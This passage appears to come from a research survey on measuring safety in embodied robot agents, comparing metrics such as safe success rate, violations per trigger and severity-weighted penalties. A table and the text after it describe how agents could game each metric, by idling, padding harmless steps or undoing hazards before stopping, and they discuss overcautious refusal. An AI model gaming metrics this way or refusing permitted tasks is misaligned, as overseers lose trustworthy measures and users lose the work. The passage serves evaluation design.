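The safe success rate is the best single measure for ranking agents, because an agent gets credit only if it finishes the chore and follows the rules. Luo and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both use it as their main measure. It does not show why an agent failed, and it counts a door left open the same as a fire. Publishing the unsafe success rate beside it partly solves the first problem. The two rates add up to the ordinary success rate, so readers can see how often an agent finished the chore but broke a rule.

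The number of violations per trigger measures how reliably an agent handles each risky moment. In *SafeManip*, this measure ranked the controllers in the same order as the share of attempts with a violation did, on both sets of tasks. It was mainly useful there for explaining differences between controllers and between types of hazard.

Time spent in an unsafe state matters for hazards such as an open fridge, but it depends heavily on when the evaluator stops watching. In "erased", the spoon is in the running microwave for a minute. In "left on", the microwave runs unnecessarily for as long as the evaluator watches, whether that is five seconds or ten minutes.

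Huang and colleagues divide the time spent in violation by the number of triggers, and the result can move in the opposite direction from the violation count. On longer kitchen tasks, violations per trigger rose, but the share of the attempt spent in violation per trigger fell because each violation took up less of a longer attempt. Contamination lasted longest, partly because the kitchen simulator has no action for sanitising the robot, so a contaminated robot stays that way until the episode ends.

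A severity-weighted penalty can reflect that some violations are worse than others. Farag and colleagues rate running a microwave with metal inside as severe and leaving a microwave on as high, one level lower, so "erased" would be penalized more than "left on". But adding up such ratings can produce strange results. Their severe level starts at 8.5 and their low level at 1, so nine open cupboards at 1 point each would outweigh a spoon in a running microwave at 8.5. Reporting the number of violations at each level is safer.

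Damage is closer to what people care about, but a careless robot can avoid causing any by luck. The spoon in "erased" also does no damage if the simulator does not model sparks. A damage score can therefore complement the rules but not replace them.

Combining final-state success and violations into one number hides important differences. Suppose a score subtracts half a point for each violation from the final-state score. A robot that always acts as in "erased" averages 0.5, with a safe success rate of 0%. A robot that acts as in "clean" half the time and as in "idle" the other half also averages 0.5, but its safe success rate is 50%.

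People can ignore safety figures that are reported separately from the success score. Srivastava and colleagues reported two disturbance measures beside BEHAVIOR's success score, and the later competition dropped both. A benchmark could keep safety in the ranking by ranking agents on safe success, and still show the details by publishing the other figures beside it.

### How agents could exploit each measure

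An agent can improve most of these figures without becoming safer. A developer may cause this unintentionally by choosing the controller version with the best figure.

| Measure | Way to exploit it | Figure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state score with safety predicates | Create a hazard and remove it before stopping | Violations recorded during the episode |
| Share of episodes with a violation | Do nothing | Success rate and share of episodes in which the agent engages with the task |
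| Violations per trigger | Avoid risky steps, or repeat harmless ones | Share of expected rules triggered, and a separate rate for each rule |
| Time in an unsafe state | Commit brief but serious violations | Number of violations at each severity level |
| Severity-weighted cost | Refuse whenever a hazard is possible | Success in matching scenes without the hazard |
| Damage | Take risks that seldom cause damage | Violations per trigger |
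| Safe success rate | Take a dangerous route that no rule covers | Disturbance count and review of a sample of traces |

Doing nothing is the easiest case to detect. *LEASH* (2026), which tests robots controlled by AI agents, classifies each attempt as harm, safe success or safe incomplete, so an "idle" attempt would count as safe incomplete. These categories are clearer than a plain safety rate, but the harm category doesn't show whether the robot finished the task. Peng and colleagues use four categories, one for each combination of success or failure with safe or unsafe execution.

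To account for agents that act but avoid the difficult steps, Huang and colleagues measure coverage, the share of the rules triggered in human demonstrations that an attempt also triggers. If the "clean" episode served as the demonstration, coverage would be 3/3 in each of the first three episodes and 0/3 in "idle". Across the controllers they tested, coverage correlated with the success rate at +0.98. The total number of triggers correlated with it at −0.97, because failing robots repeatedly retried grasps and bumped into things without getting far into the task.

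Low coverage is not always a fault. An agent that heats the potato in a pan triggers the stove rules, if there are any, but none of the microwave rules. When coverage is low, the evaluator should check the trace before reducing the score.

Repeating harmless steps raises the trigger count and so lowers the violation rate. If the agent in "erased" opened and closed the microwave ten more times before stopping, it would have one violation in 14 triggers, and its rate would fall from 0.25 to 0.07, though the rate for the metal rule alone would still be 1/1.

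Overcaution is harder to recognise from a single scene, because an agent may stop for safety reasons or because it doesn't know how to continue. Running the potato task again without the spoon would help tell the two apart. If the agent then heats the slice, it probably stopped the first time because of the hazard. Stopping is still not the best response, since the agent could have moved the spoon. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* argues that a useful system should remove a hazard when it has permission and a safe way to do so.

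*Look Before You Jump In* uses such matching scenes. It tested 12 agents that plan with vision-language models. Ten recognised more than 87% of hazardous instructions as risky, but only two refused safely in more than 70% of the hazardous episodes when they had to act. Models that controlled the robot directly rarely caused harm, but they also completed few of the safe tasks. Training them on demonstrations without hazards led them to complete more safe tasks and carry out more hazardous ones, so their low harm rates before training reflected limited ability more than caution.

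### The objection to process rules

Defenders of final-state scoring can reply that a rule about how the robot reaches the goal may reject a good solution, which is the problem final-state scoring was meant to solve. Someone also has to write, test and maintain every rule.

*SafeManip* provides evidence for both complaints. Huang and colleagues present ten readable rule templates but warn that most of them would give wrong verdicts on real recordings if a program applied them literally. For example, one template requires a robot to hold an object stably until releasing it. Applied literally, this rule penalizes an attempt that ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly. It can also pass an attempt in which the object slips out of the gripper, because the program may mistake the slip for a release.

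Two rules replaced this template. One checks that the object does not shift in the gripper, without requiring a release. The other checks that the release was intentional. Another template required a robot that hits an obstacle while moving a door to retreat and return the door to a safe state. This would have failed a robot that reasonably gave up on the door, so the working rule requires only that the robot begin to back off within five seconds. The ten templates eventually became 20 rules built from 52 predicates.

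Attaching rules to object properties reduces the labour considerably. In the potato kitchen, a single rule about metal covers the spoon, a knife and a sheet of foil. The 20 rules cover 90 tasks in two simulators. The catalogue behind them describes 262 kinds of object and fixture using 60 properties, and a new object inherits every rule that applies to its properties. Researchers can add another simulator by writing a module that reads its state, without changing the rules.

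Property rules can still reject legitimate ways to complete a task. Some microwaves come with a metal rack that is safe to use, and the metal rule would flag it until someone added an exception. Properties also capture little about how objects are arranged, such as whether a bottle is leaning on a can, so designers still have to write some checks for individual tasks.

Reporting the task score separately answers more of the objection about routes. An agent that heats the potato in an unexpected way keeps its full task score even if a safety rule flags it, and a reviewer can decide whether the agent or the rule was wrong. This works only if the episode continues after a violation, as it does in Peng and colleagues' work. Keeping the traces also helps. The *SafeManip* monitors run on recorded states, so researchers can correct a rule and rescore old attempts without rerunning the robots.

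A faulty rule would still affect a ranking based on safe success. Luo and colleagues guard against impossible rules by keeping a task only if it has at least one safe solution and the safety check does not classify every success as unsafe. This filter would not reveal a rule that forbids one of several good routes. To find such rules, designers could have many people do the same chore carefully, each in their own way, and then review every violation the program reports.
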